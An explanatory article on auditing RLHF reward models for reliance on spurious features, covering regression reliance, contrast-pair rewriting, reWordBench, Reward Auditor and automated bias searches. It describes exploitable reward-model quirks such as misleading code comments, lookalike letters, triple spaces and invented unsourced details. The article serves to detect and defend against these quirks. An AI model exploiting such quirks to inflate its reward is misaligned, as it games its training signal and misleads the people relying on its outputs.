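# Auditing learned reward models for reliance on a few spurious features

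## What does it mean for a reward model to rely on a spurious feature?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores how good the response is. Developers build one when nobody can write a formula for the quality they want, such as helpfulness or a well-judged tone. They collect comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another AI system, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and they train the network to score the picked response higher. They then use its scores to train a second model, the policy, which writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect preference data for a reward model, then optimise the language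 model against the reward model's scores.

A reward model's score is a stand-in for quality, and the network can compute it from features nobody intended it to use. If the longer response won most of the comparisons, a network that measures little except length will reproduce most of them. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) illustrates the general worry with a system that learns what people value by observing them drive. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the system ends up rewarding braking while the light is on. The light accompanies good braking in every recorded drive, but drivers don't brake because of it, and a car trained on this reward would probably be unsafe.

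### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that a judge prefers i to j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), this becomes

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either. With a gap of 1, the judge picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the pairs. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single score.

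The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. A raw score of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

Developers use the finished score in two main ways. The first is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy to raise its average score, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a reference policy. The optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(score / β), so a response that scores β more than another gains a factor of about 2.7 in relative probability. Because the size of the score gaps matters, two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still produce different policies. The second way is best-of-N, which draws N responses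 from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, with no further training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also lists automated red-teaming (the machine search for inputs that make a model misbehave) and data filtering as uses. A flaw in the reward model carries over into all of these uses.

A classifier, by contrast, is trained on inputs that each have their own label, such as "correct" or "incorrect", and learns to predict that label. Some reward models for mathematics work this way, including the outcome reward models that Lambert describes. They learn from solutions marked right or wrong and output a probability of correctness, which has an absolute meaning that a preference score lacks.

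Easy cues pose the same danger to reward models as to image classifiers. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. One rule that fits the data is to name the animal correctly. Another is to name it correctly if the pixel is red and give the opposite answer if it is yellow. Both rules are perfect on the training photographs, but they disagree on every photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow. A reward model under the Bradley–Terry formula is also a classifier, but of pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its training as logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no labels, on differences in reward. Questions and theorems about which inputs a classifier uses are therefore relevant to reward models too.

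### Features and where to measure them

A feature is any measurable property of an input. For a response, it might be the number of tokens, the number of hedging phrases, or whether the response agrees with the user (coded as 1 or 0). In theoretical work, a feature is often the value of one input coordinate.

A spurious feature predicts the label in the data at hand but does not itself make an output better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test for features on a fixed list. A feature is spurious if learning its value does not change the expected true quality of the response for someone who already knows the prompt and all the other features on the list. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the list. Suppose that quality consists of correctness alone and that correct answers tend to be long. Length is spurious if correctness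 is on the list, but it becomes relevant if correctness is removed, because length is then the only available information about whether the answer is right.

The test also requires changing the feature while holding the others fixed, which ordinary text does not always allow. Lamparth and colleagues give the example of length and exclamation marks. One can usually lengthen a response without adding an exclamation mark, but a very short response cannot hold many of them, so the two features are not fully independent.

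Measured reliance also depends on the audit distribution, the set of inputs on which an auditor measures the reward model, as well as on the network itself. These inputs could be a sample of the reference policy's responses, the preference data that trained the reward model, a curated benchmark or traffic from deployment. The measurement may no longer hold once a policy starts optimising against the score and its outputs change.

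### Reliance is not correlation

Reliance means how much the score changes with a feature when the other listed features stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues measure it by the best linear fit. Stack the listed features into a vector Φ, let R be the reward model's score, and let E stand for the average over the audit distribution. The linear reliance is

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[ΦR].

The second factor, E[ΦR], records how each feature moves together with the score. The first records how the features move together with one another, and multiplying by its inverse takes out what they share. The result is the list of coefficients from an ordinary least-squares regression of the score on the features. (In the form given here it has no intercept, so it is easiest to read when features and score all have an average of zero.)

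If two features, correctness and length, are each standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and have a correlation of 0.6, the inverse of their correlation matrix has 1.5625 on its diagonal and −0.9375 off it.

Consider first a reward model whose score equals correctness and nothing else. Its average product with correctness is 1 and with length 0.6, so it correlates 0.60 with length. Its reliance on length is −0.9375 × 1 + 1.5625 × 0.6 = 0. Now let the score be 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × length. The two average products become 0.88 and 0.72, the standard deviation of the score is about 0.91, and the correlation with length comes to 0.72 / 0.91, or about 0.79. The reliance on length is −0.9375 × 0.88 + 1.5625 × 0.72 = 0.3, exactly the weight that went in. Scores that subtract something for length make the contrast sharper:

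| Score | Correlation with length | Reliance on length |
|---|---|---|
| correctness | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × length | 0.79 | 0.3 |
| correctness − 0.3 × length | 0.35 | −0.3 |
| correctness − 0.6 × length | 0 | −0.6 |

The reward model in the bottom row has the strongest reliance in the table, but it would pass any check that tests only for a correlation with length.

Early evidence of length bias was mostly correlational. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots score against length for 4,000 responses, using a reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data, and shows a strong correlation. That is good reason to suspect length bias, but the cases in either of the first two rows could produce the same plot. Fein and colleagues define length bias more strictly, as a difference in reward caused by length when correctness is held fixed. They found it in all five reward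 models they examined. An older model gave higher rewards to verbose answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, gave them lower rewards.

Linear reliance also has limits. If we leave correctness off the feature list, the regression assigns the first reward model in the table a reliance of 0.6 on length, because no other listed feature can account for the reward.

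The audit distribution matters when the score is not a linear function of the features. Lamparth and colleagues show that if the score is exactly linear, g returns the true coefficients on any distribution in which no feature is a fixed combination of the others. But real scores are nonlinear. The survey by Lamparth and colleagues includes a finding that the relation between reward and length flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, so auditing short responses would show a steeper dependence on length than auditing long ones.

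Pooling prompts creates a subtler problem. Hard questions draw longer answers, and a reward model may score all answers to hard questions higher. The pooled regression will then show reliance on length even if length makes no difference among answers to the same question. Lamparth and colleagues propose subtracting each prompt's average from the features and from the score before fitting. If the measured reliance is large before this step and small after it, it comes from differences between prompts. Those differences don't affect Bradley–Terry comparisons or best-of-N, which only compare answers to the same prompt.

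### Three meanings of "simple"

People often explain spurious features by saying that networks prefer simple rules. "Simple" can mean at least three things here, and they come apart.

It can mean that the score depends on few features. Aaronson and colleagues use this sense, calling a model k-sparse if its output depends on at most k of its input features. The rule that uses only the animal is simpler than the rule that also uses the pixel, because it depends on one feature instead of two.

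Simple reliance can also mean that a feature's effect is linear. Suppose the score is the square of standardised length, minus 1, so that very short and very long responses both do well. If length follows a bell curve, the linear reliance on length is zero, although the score depends on nothing else. Milder departures from linearity occur in practice. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that earlier corrections for length typically either assumed a linear relation between length and reward or did not characterise its form, and it fits a curve instead. Fein and colleagues apply "linear" to the inside of the network, where they call a bias low-complexity if removing one direction from the network's activations largely corrects it. Their definition concerns how the network stores a feature and does not require the score to rise in a straight line with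 that feature.

The remaining sense is that a network learns the rule easily, which depends on the architecture, the data and the training method. Michaud and colleagues trained networks to predict when the player scores a point in Atari games. In Seaquest, the network came to depend mostly on the on-screen score display. The display changes at the moment of the reward, so the network did not need to read the digits. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and the network tracked the ball instead. The Seaquest cue spreads over many pixels, so it is not sparse in the raw input, but it was easy to learn. An auditor who tests for few features or for linear effects has not tested whether a rule is easy to learn.

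### Why the comparisons cannot settle the matter

The preference data themselves do not show which features are spurious. There are several reasons for this, some much more important than others.

Many reward functions fit the same comparisons exactly, since adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes no predicted choice. Richer models leave even more ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that if a reward model gives each response an uncertainty as well as an average score, comparisons alone cannot determine either, because scaling both together changes no prediction. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates a result of Skalse and colleagues for behaviour that unfolds over several steps. In that setting, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of each sequence up to a constant, but not necessarily how that total divides among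 the steps. This ambiguity does not by itself hide a spurious feature. For example, adding a constant changes neither the best-of-N choice nor the optimal policy.

Gaps in coverage hide spurious features. Suppose that in every recorded pair the winner is correct and long, and the loser is neither. Rewards based on correctness, length, or any mixture of the two with the same total weight then give the same score gap on every pair, so they all fit the data equally well. They disagree only when the features are separated, as when a short correct answer is paired with a long wrong one. At a correlation of 0.6 some such pairs will occur, and enough of them would separate the two features. But a reward model has thousands of possible cues, most of which nobody has listed, and no dataset contains the pairs needed to separate them all. Formal guarantees tend to assume that the data include these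 pairs. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), for instance, defines an identifiable preference model using an infinite dataset in which every possible pair appears infinitely often.

Michaud and colleagues found a gap of this kind in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal block and covering it. They trained a network on the true rewards, which are more informative than comparisons, and its outputs closely matched those rewards in the training environment. But tests on hand-made inputs showed that it had learned to output about 0 when a goal block was visible and about 1 when none was. Its output was close to 1 even when the goal block had been deleted from the image rather than covered by the agent.

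The Bradley–Terry formula may also misdescribe how the judges choose. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores reproduces their choices, so the fitted scores can only approximate them. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever the formula fails to capture the preferences, the best-fitting reward depends on the distribution of the responses being compared. More data from the same source will not remove that dependence.

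Even with perfect coverage and a correct formula, comparisons would reveal what influences annotators' choices, which is not always what makes a response better. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously mistake a longer answer for a more thorough one. The preference for length in the data is fairly small. In work that Lamparth and colleagues survey, always choosing the longer response matches 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, and 57.7% in another preference dataset. A reward model that faithfully reproduced this preference would be an accurate model of its data, so calling it biased requires a judgement from outside the comparisons: a check of correctness, a controlled experiment or an explicit decision that length should not count.

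That decision is difficult for length because length is partly informative. A longer answer can be better because it covers more, and the same survey cites evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words carry real content. It also reports that two methods for suppressing length across the board reduced the correlation between reward and length, but overall agreement with human preferences fell, and the failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Length in such data reflects both a legitimate signal and padding, and a single coefficient cannot separate them. Fein and colleagues therefore require only that verbosity alone never lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one, not that the model be neutral about length in general. An auditor can check this requirement wherever the right answer is known.

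## How do you test for a feature you already suspect?

An auditor who suspects that a reward model favours long or confident answers can often test this using only some texts and the model's scores for them. The tests differ mainly in what else could explain a positive result.

Michaud and colleagues made an early case for testing the reward model itself. The usual practice was to train a policy on the learned reward and watch how it behaved. If it behaved badly, nobody could tell whether the reward was wrong or the training had failed to optimise a good reward. Michaud and colleagues instead used a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most affect the output, to form a hypothesis about what the network uses, and then tested it with hand-made inputs. In the grid world described earlier, the network had learned to give no reward while a goal block is visible, and the map suggested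 this rule. One test image had two goal blocks, one of them covered by the agent. The correct reward was 1, but the network returned about 0.

Yet policies trained on this faulty reward did almost as well as policies trained on the correct one, even in a version of the world with two goals. A positive test therefore proves that the score depends on the feature, but not that this dependence will make a policy fail. Michaud and colleagues gave a hypothetical example of such a failure, in which the faulty reward would lead the agent straight to an object that removes every goal block when touched.

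### Using text that already exists

The easiest test is to correlate the reward model's score with the feature. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for length, using reward models built on Llama-7B, a small language model. They trained on three datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers), Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (machine-generated preferences between dialogue replies). For each prompt, they correlated length with score across eight responses. The correlations averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

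All eight responses answer the same prompt, so these figures can't come from differences between prompts. They could still come from differences in content between longer and shorter answers.

Singhal and colleagues then balanced the training data so that, for any given difference in length, the shorter answer was preferred as often as the longer one. The correlation fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but accuracy fell too. On WebGPT it dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation only moved from 0.67 to 0.62, and it cannot show whether the model still used length or something that tends to come with it.

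Regression with controls, the linear reliance g defined earlier, can separate the effects of different features, but only for features that are on the list and that vary separately in the sample. If every long answer uses bullet points and no short one does, the regression can't separate the effect of length from that of bullet points.

Stratified accuracy requires pairs of answers where the better one is known. The auditor splits the pairs by whether the better answer is the longer or the shorter one, and computes the reward model's accuracy in each group. Suppose the better answer is longer in 60% of pairs, and the model is right on 90% of those and 65% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but its accuracy differs by 25 points between the groups. This gap doesn't prove that the model relies on length, because pairs in which the shorter answer is better may be harder to judge for other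 reasons.

Singhal and colleagues also measured how much of the reward gain from reinforcement learning came from longer responses. Training had lengthened the average WebGPT response from 100 to 230 tokens. They sorted responses into 20-token buckets and measured how much the reward rose within each bucket. These rises accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, and the shift towards longer responses accounted for the rest. This probably overstates the role of length itself, because a policy that learns to answer more completely will also write longer responses, and the calculation attributes that improvement to length.

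In one experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a response came to a target length. Language models standing in for human judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the length-only policy did slightly better than the standard one. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain these results. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer WebGPT answers than the length-only policy wrote, but won only 48% of the time, so training on length alone changed something besides length. These results are for small models from 2023, and Fein and colleagues found newer reward models that penalise verbosity.

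### Changing the text

An auditor can test a suspected feature by editing it in a response and comparing the two versions' scores, instead of relying on variation already in the data. Any difference in score within this contrast pair must come from the edit. A search-and-replace is enough to change exclamation marks, but changing tone or confidence requires rewriting the response. Auditors usually use a language model for this, and language models tend to fix other things too, which can also affect the score.

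Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how testing a feature by rewriting texts can mislead. They asked a language model to flip the sentiment of a text and change nothing else, but it nearly always corrected typos as well. Suppose positive sentiment adds 0.5 to a score and clean spelling adds 0.3. If a negative review with typos scores 1.0, its positive rewrite scores 1.8, so sentiment appears to be worth 0.8. A positive review with typos scores 1.5 and its negative rewrite scores 1.3, so sentiment appears to be worth 0.2. Neither estimate matches the true value of 0.5, and the average over a dataset depends on its mix of positive and negative reviews.

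Reber and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite twice. The auditor turns the negative review into a positive one, which scores 1.8, then turns that back into a negative one, which scores 1.3. Both rewrites have clean spelling, so the difference between them, 0.5, is the true effect. Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the right answer on average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature.

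The first condition is plausible for typos but looks much less plausible for length. A model adds facts and examples when asked to expand an answer and removes them when asked to shorten one, so the side effects are opposite and rewriting twice won't cancel them.

It therefore makes sense to check the rewrites before scoring them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does this on 50 response pairs, comparing three rewriting methods: random edits, a direct instruction to add or remove a property, and an instruction that also points to the passages where the property appears. Two language models grade each rewrite from 1 to 10 on whether it changed the target property and left the rest alone. One of the graders, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the rewrites, so it is not fully independent.

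### reWordBench: edits that should not change the ranking

An auditor can also make edits that don't change which of two responses is better, and count how often the reward model's preference changes. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such transformations to RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. Some use fixed templates, such as putting quotation marks around the text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as adding typos or translating the text into Spanish and back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety.

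They judged rankings instead of raw scores because few edits are perfectly neutral. Putting quotation marks around a response might reasonably lower its score for style, but putting them around both responses shouldn't change which one ranks higher.

The models came from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard on 2 December 2024. Seven return a score and have 3 to 27 billion parameters. Three have 8 or 70 billion parameters and are generative, meaning they read both responses and name the better one. A later version of the study adds GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of pairs that three of the models ranked correctly before and after some of the edits. The percentages before editing vary because each edit applies to only some of the pairs.

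| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | internlm2-20b-reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around everything | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Letters swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Answer formats exchanged (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
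| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

The two code edits make a good experiment together. A comment doesn't affect what a program does. When both programs carry the same comment, these three models rank them about as well as before, so adding a comment doesn't by itself hurt their rankings. When the comments differ, two of the three score well below the 50% that guessing would give, so their rankings follow the comments more often than the code. Eight of the ten models in Wu and colleagues' table fall below 50% on this edit.

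In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the right answer is in a LaTeX box and the wrong one follows the heading "# Answer", so a model could score perfectly on these pairs by choosing the boxed answer. Stratified accuracy could not reveal this, because the benchmark has no pairs with the formats reversed. The mathematics edit creates such pairs by swapping the formats. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model then loses 22 points, while internlm2-20b-reward loses none.

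Paraphrasing is less informative about causes because it changes vocabulary, rhythm and length together. A 16-point drop shows that the model is brittle but doesn't identify the feature responsible. Some of the drop may also come from changes in meaning, since a language model wrote the paraphrases and Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand.

The benchmark shows that accuracy on the original pairs is a poor predictor of robustness. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 transformations. Wu and colleagues also trained a more robust reward model by adding a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On the harder chat questions, the average loss of accuracy fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and robustness also improved on edits that were not used in training. However, accuracy on the original pairs fell from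 70.6% to 66.4%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has since used the same transformations to compare training methods on reward models built from Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

### How many pairs are enough?

Wu and colleagues report drops in accuracy without significance tests. A drop of 70 points hardly needs one, but most audits produce smaller effects, and whether those are statistically significant depends partly on the number of pairs.

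Suppose an auditor collects 400 pairs of equally correct answers, each pair from a different prompt, and the reward model prefers the longer answer in 232 of them, or 58%. If length made no difference, we would expect 200, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. The result is therefore

z = (232 − 200) / 10 = 3.2

standard deviations above expectation. The chance of a result at least this far from 200 in either direction is about 0.0014. For one test planned in advance, that is clear evidence of a preference for the longer answer. (Whether the preference is for length or for the extra detail that comes with it depends on how the auditor made the pairs.)

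Suppose length was one of 50 features the auditor tested. With a threshold of 5% for each, we would expect 2.5 false alarms if the reward model ignored all 50 features, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 50 = 0.001 and keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The length count of 232 just misses this threshold, since 233 would have passed by the same approximation. The auditor should therefore collect more pairs rather than conclude that length doesn't matter.

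The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the true effect. If the model scores the longer answer higher 58% of the time, about 300 pairs give an 80% chance of passing the 5% threshold, and about 660 give the same chance of passing 0.001. For a true rate of 55%, you need roughly 780 and 1,700. These numbers assume independent pairs, and ten pairs from the same prompt carry less information than ten from different prompts.

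The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the features the auditor flags, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The auditor sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 50, and flags every feature up to that rank. If length's p-value of 0.0014 is the second smallest, its threshold is 0.002, so the auditor flags length. The procedure suits a first screening, where a false alarm only leads to a follow-up test. Some correction is needed more when an automated search, rather than a person, proposes the features.

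With enough data, even a small effect can have a small p-value. With 40,000 pairs, a preference of 51% gives z = 4, although a one-point difference from 50% may not matter in practice. An audit report should give the effect size alongside the p-value.

### Reward Auditor: significance and size together

*Reward Auditor*, a 2025 preprint by Zang, Wei and colleagues, combines both in one procedure and applies it to 26 reward models. The procedure makes ten kinds of edit to pairs from RM-Bench, a benchmark that covers chat, mathematics, code and safety. Five alter the prompt: emphasis marks, spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The other five alter the responses: synonyms, expansion, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with expansion and Markdown.

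For each pair, they take the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the correct choice, before the edit (M) and after it (M′). The difference Δ = M − M′ is positive if the model became less confident. The test statistic over N pairs is

t = mean(Δ) / (sd(Δ) / √N),

and the effect size, known as Cohen's d, is mean(Δ) / sd(Δ). Working with probabilities makes the test more sensitive than counting reversals, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves the ranking intact but still registers.

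To get a p-value, they flip the sign of each Δ at random, recompute t, and repeat this B times. If the edit made no systematic difference, each sign was equally likely to be positive or negative, so the flipped versions show what chance alone produces. If c of them give a t at least as large as the real one, then p = (c + 1) / (B + 1). The test doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve, an assumption Zang and colleagues found was often false. Since p can't be smaller than 1 / (B + 1), B must be at least 999 for an auditor who needs to reach 0.001.

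A reward model fails an edit if p is below the significance threshold and the effect size exceeds a margin the auditor chooses. For the ten edits together, Zang and colleagues propose a variant of Benjamini–Hochberg that sets a more lenient threshold where real effects seem more common.

In the detailed results, 22 of the 26 models showed a significant loss of confidence on the chat pairs under at least one edit. (The text of the preprint gives 80.7%, which would be 21.) Of the 260 model-edit combinations, 107 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 13, so multiple testing can't explain the overall pattern. All 22 models lost confidence after translation and 20 did after synonym substitution, but only four did after expansion and two after emphasis marks were added to the prompt.

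These do not measure reliance on particular features. A model may lose confidence after translation just because it handles the other language less well. The expansion edit makes responses longer, more detailed and more structured at once, so it can't isolate the effect of length. It also expands both responses in a pair, so the difference in length between them may barely change. An auditor who suspects a length bias should lengthen only one of the two.

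The test is also one-sided, so it detects only losses of confidence. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B became more confident after expansion (d = −0.38) and after Markdown formatting (d = −0.49). Those are large changes for edits meant to be neutral, but the model passes on both.

In Reward Auditor, Zang and colleagues found far fewer failures on mathematics and code than on chat and safety, whereas in reWordBench, Wu and colleagues found some of the worst failures on code. These results are compatible because Wu and colleagues planted misleading comments in the programs, while the edits in Reward Auditor imitate ordinary variation in style. How robust a reward model looks in a domain depends heavily on which edits the auditor chose.

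Zang and colleagues also checked whether the audit predicts problems in training. They trained two policies on each of five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. One policy was trained with clean prompts, and the other with edited prompts and responses steered towards the edited styles. GPT-4o compared the two. The higher the measured risk, the worse the policy trained with edited prompts did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88. That is encouraging, but it rests on ten reward models chosen from the two ends of the scale, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would across all 26.

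## How do you find a spurious feature nobody has named?

An auditor who has never thought of triple spaces between words won't make contrast pairs to test for them, and a regression can't measure reliance on a feature it doesn't include. To find such features, the auditor needs a way to generate candidates and discard the many that are wrong.

If the candidate responses are short enough, the auditor can try them all. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for the single tokens that reward models score highest and lowest, using prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" But Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that it is unclear how the results extend to the prompts people normally write. Nobody can try every possible full-length response, so several recent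 methods use a language model to suggest what to test.

### Letting a language model propose candidates

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (ICML 2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used this method to search Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on RewardBench 2.

Under one definition, a feature A is a bias if adding it to responses raises the reward model's score on average, but a judge more often prefers the versions without it. That is, R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, where R(A) is the average difference in score between responses with and without A, and J(A) is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting ties as half. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model used in place of human judges. This definition is narrower than that of a spurious feature because A must make the response worse in the judge's view.

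The search runs separately on each of 20 topics, such as Python debugging or conspiracy theories, since a reward model may favour a feature on only some kinds of prompt. It has four steps:

1. **Propose.** Six open language models answer prompts on the topic, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggests features that set the high-scoring ones apart. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores it sees, so that high-reward answers look like bad ones, to steer it towards undesirable features. They also don't mention reward-model biases, in case it just lists the well-known ones.
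2. **Test.** A language model adds each candidate feature to some answers with as few other changes as possible. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions.
3. **Select.** The search drops candidates that do badly on either measure. From the rest, it favours those that no other candidate beats on both measures at once.
4. **Vary.** A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the search returns to the second step.

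The main runs start with 64 candidates and go through five rounds of testing, for a total of 320 candidates per topic.

Choosing the best of 320 candidates favours those that scored well by chance. If none of them had any effect and their errors were independent, the best would still appear to be about 2.9 standard errors above zero. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the selected candidates on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies, and applied a Bonferroni correction. After they removed duplicates and kept only the features they considered undesirable, 17 candidates remained, from 7 of the 20 topics.

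They then tested the 17 candidates on a further set of unseen prompts. For each candidate, they took the second smallest of the three rewriters' p-values, doubled it, corrected it for multiple tests and required the result to be below 0.01. This way, a candidate can't pass because of a quirk of a single rewriter. Ten passed for both the reward model and the judge.

### Triple spaces and invented details

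The most surprising find came from a typo in one of the sampled answers. The proposer picked it up, and the later rounds turned it into something quite different:

| Round | Candidate feature | Change in reward | Judge preferred the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

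The first two features lowered the reward, so a search that kept only features that already raised it would have dropped them before reaching triple spacing. The proposer couldn't have found triple spacing by reading the sampled answers either, because none of them had it. The reward model preferred triple spaces on most topics that call for conversational text, but not all.

For questions about plausible but made-up events, the search also found that the reward model favoured answers that quoted a named official without a citation. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference for invented details and wrote a description of it before seeing the test results. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the altered answer in only 16% of pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 in a single pair means a 93% chance of choosing the answer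 with the invented details.

The reward model can't look up the events, so it may be giving higher scores to specific detail, true or false, rather than to falsehood itself. Adding true details to answers about real events would help separate these two explanations.

Wang and colleagues also checked seven formatting features, such as bold text, lists and emojis, that earlier work had studied. On 512 varied prompts, only bold text raised the reward, roughly in line with earlier results on a different reward model. On 64 requests for how-to guides, lists raised it as well. These results support how they measure a bias, but don't test the search, since they named the features in advance.

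To test the proposing step, they planted biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for answers that open with "Sure" or "Certainly". The proposer often found this bias even when they added enough random noise to swamp the bonus. Success depended much more on how common the feature was among the sampled answers, and was highest when many answers had it and many lacked it. (They ran only ten trials per setting.)

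The five-round search did better than a three-round version, and both did better than a flat search, which proposes all its candidates at once and keeps the best. The paper calls the flat search best-of-N, although here it selects descriptions of features instead of responses. Each search tested 320 candidates per topic, and its score was the sum of the rewards for its confirmed features, with near-duplicates discounted.

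The evidence for this ranking is weak, because each version ran only once and only six topics produced any confirmed features. The longer searches also retest the remaining candidates on new prompts each round, which may explain part of their advantage.

### Cues that a program can check

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for spurious cues in text classifiers, where each example has a correct label. A language model reads training examples without their labels and writes a one-line program for each pattern it notices, such as a check for the word "never". The auditor can then run the program on every example to determine exactly which ones contain the cue. The method can't find cues that a one-line program can't detect, such as a condescending tone.

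The method first uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select cues that predict a label in one part of the data, then checks that they also predict it in another part. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears. This describes the dataset, and a classifier trained on it may or may not use the word.

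The next step is therefore to test examples where the cue doesn't match the correct label, by checking whether the classifier mislabels non-contradictions as "contradiction" more often when they contain "never". As with stratified accuracy, a difference suggests that the classifier relies on the word but doesn't prove it.

The last step tests whether the classifier uses the cue. GPT-4o edits the text to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences. The program confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label still applies. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier uses the cue if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label and the drop is both statistically significant and larger than a set minimum.

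The search selected ten cues on MNLI. BERT, a language model from 2018, used nine of them, and the similar RoBERTa used six. Both learned from the same data, so an audit of the data alone would have missed this difference. Pairing "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold, but the test did not show that either model relied on it. Some of the confirmed effects may be overestimated, because when an example contained several cues, the edit removed them together.

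### Auditing the preference data

An auditor can also search the preference data before anyone trains a reward model. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first part of their method on RewardBench 2 without a reward model and found an odds ratio of 161 for apologetic refusals in the safety subset. But refusing can be what makes a response to a safety prompt better or worse, so even an association this strong doesn't make refusal a spurious feature.

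Movva and colleagues designed a method for preference data. They represent each response in a pair as a list of numbers and subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences, which describes each pair using about four of 32 learned features. A language model describes each feature in words, and they keep the description only if it matches the feature on other pairs. Finally, they estimate how each feature changes the chance that annotators choose a response, holding the difference in length fixed. They report finding more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that prompts language models to derive readable principles from such data.

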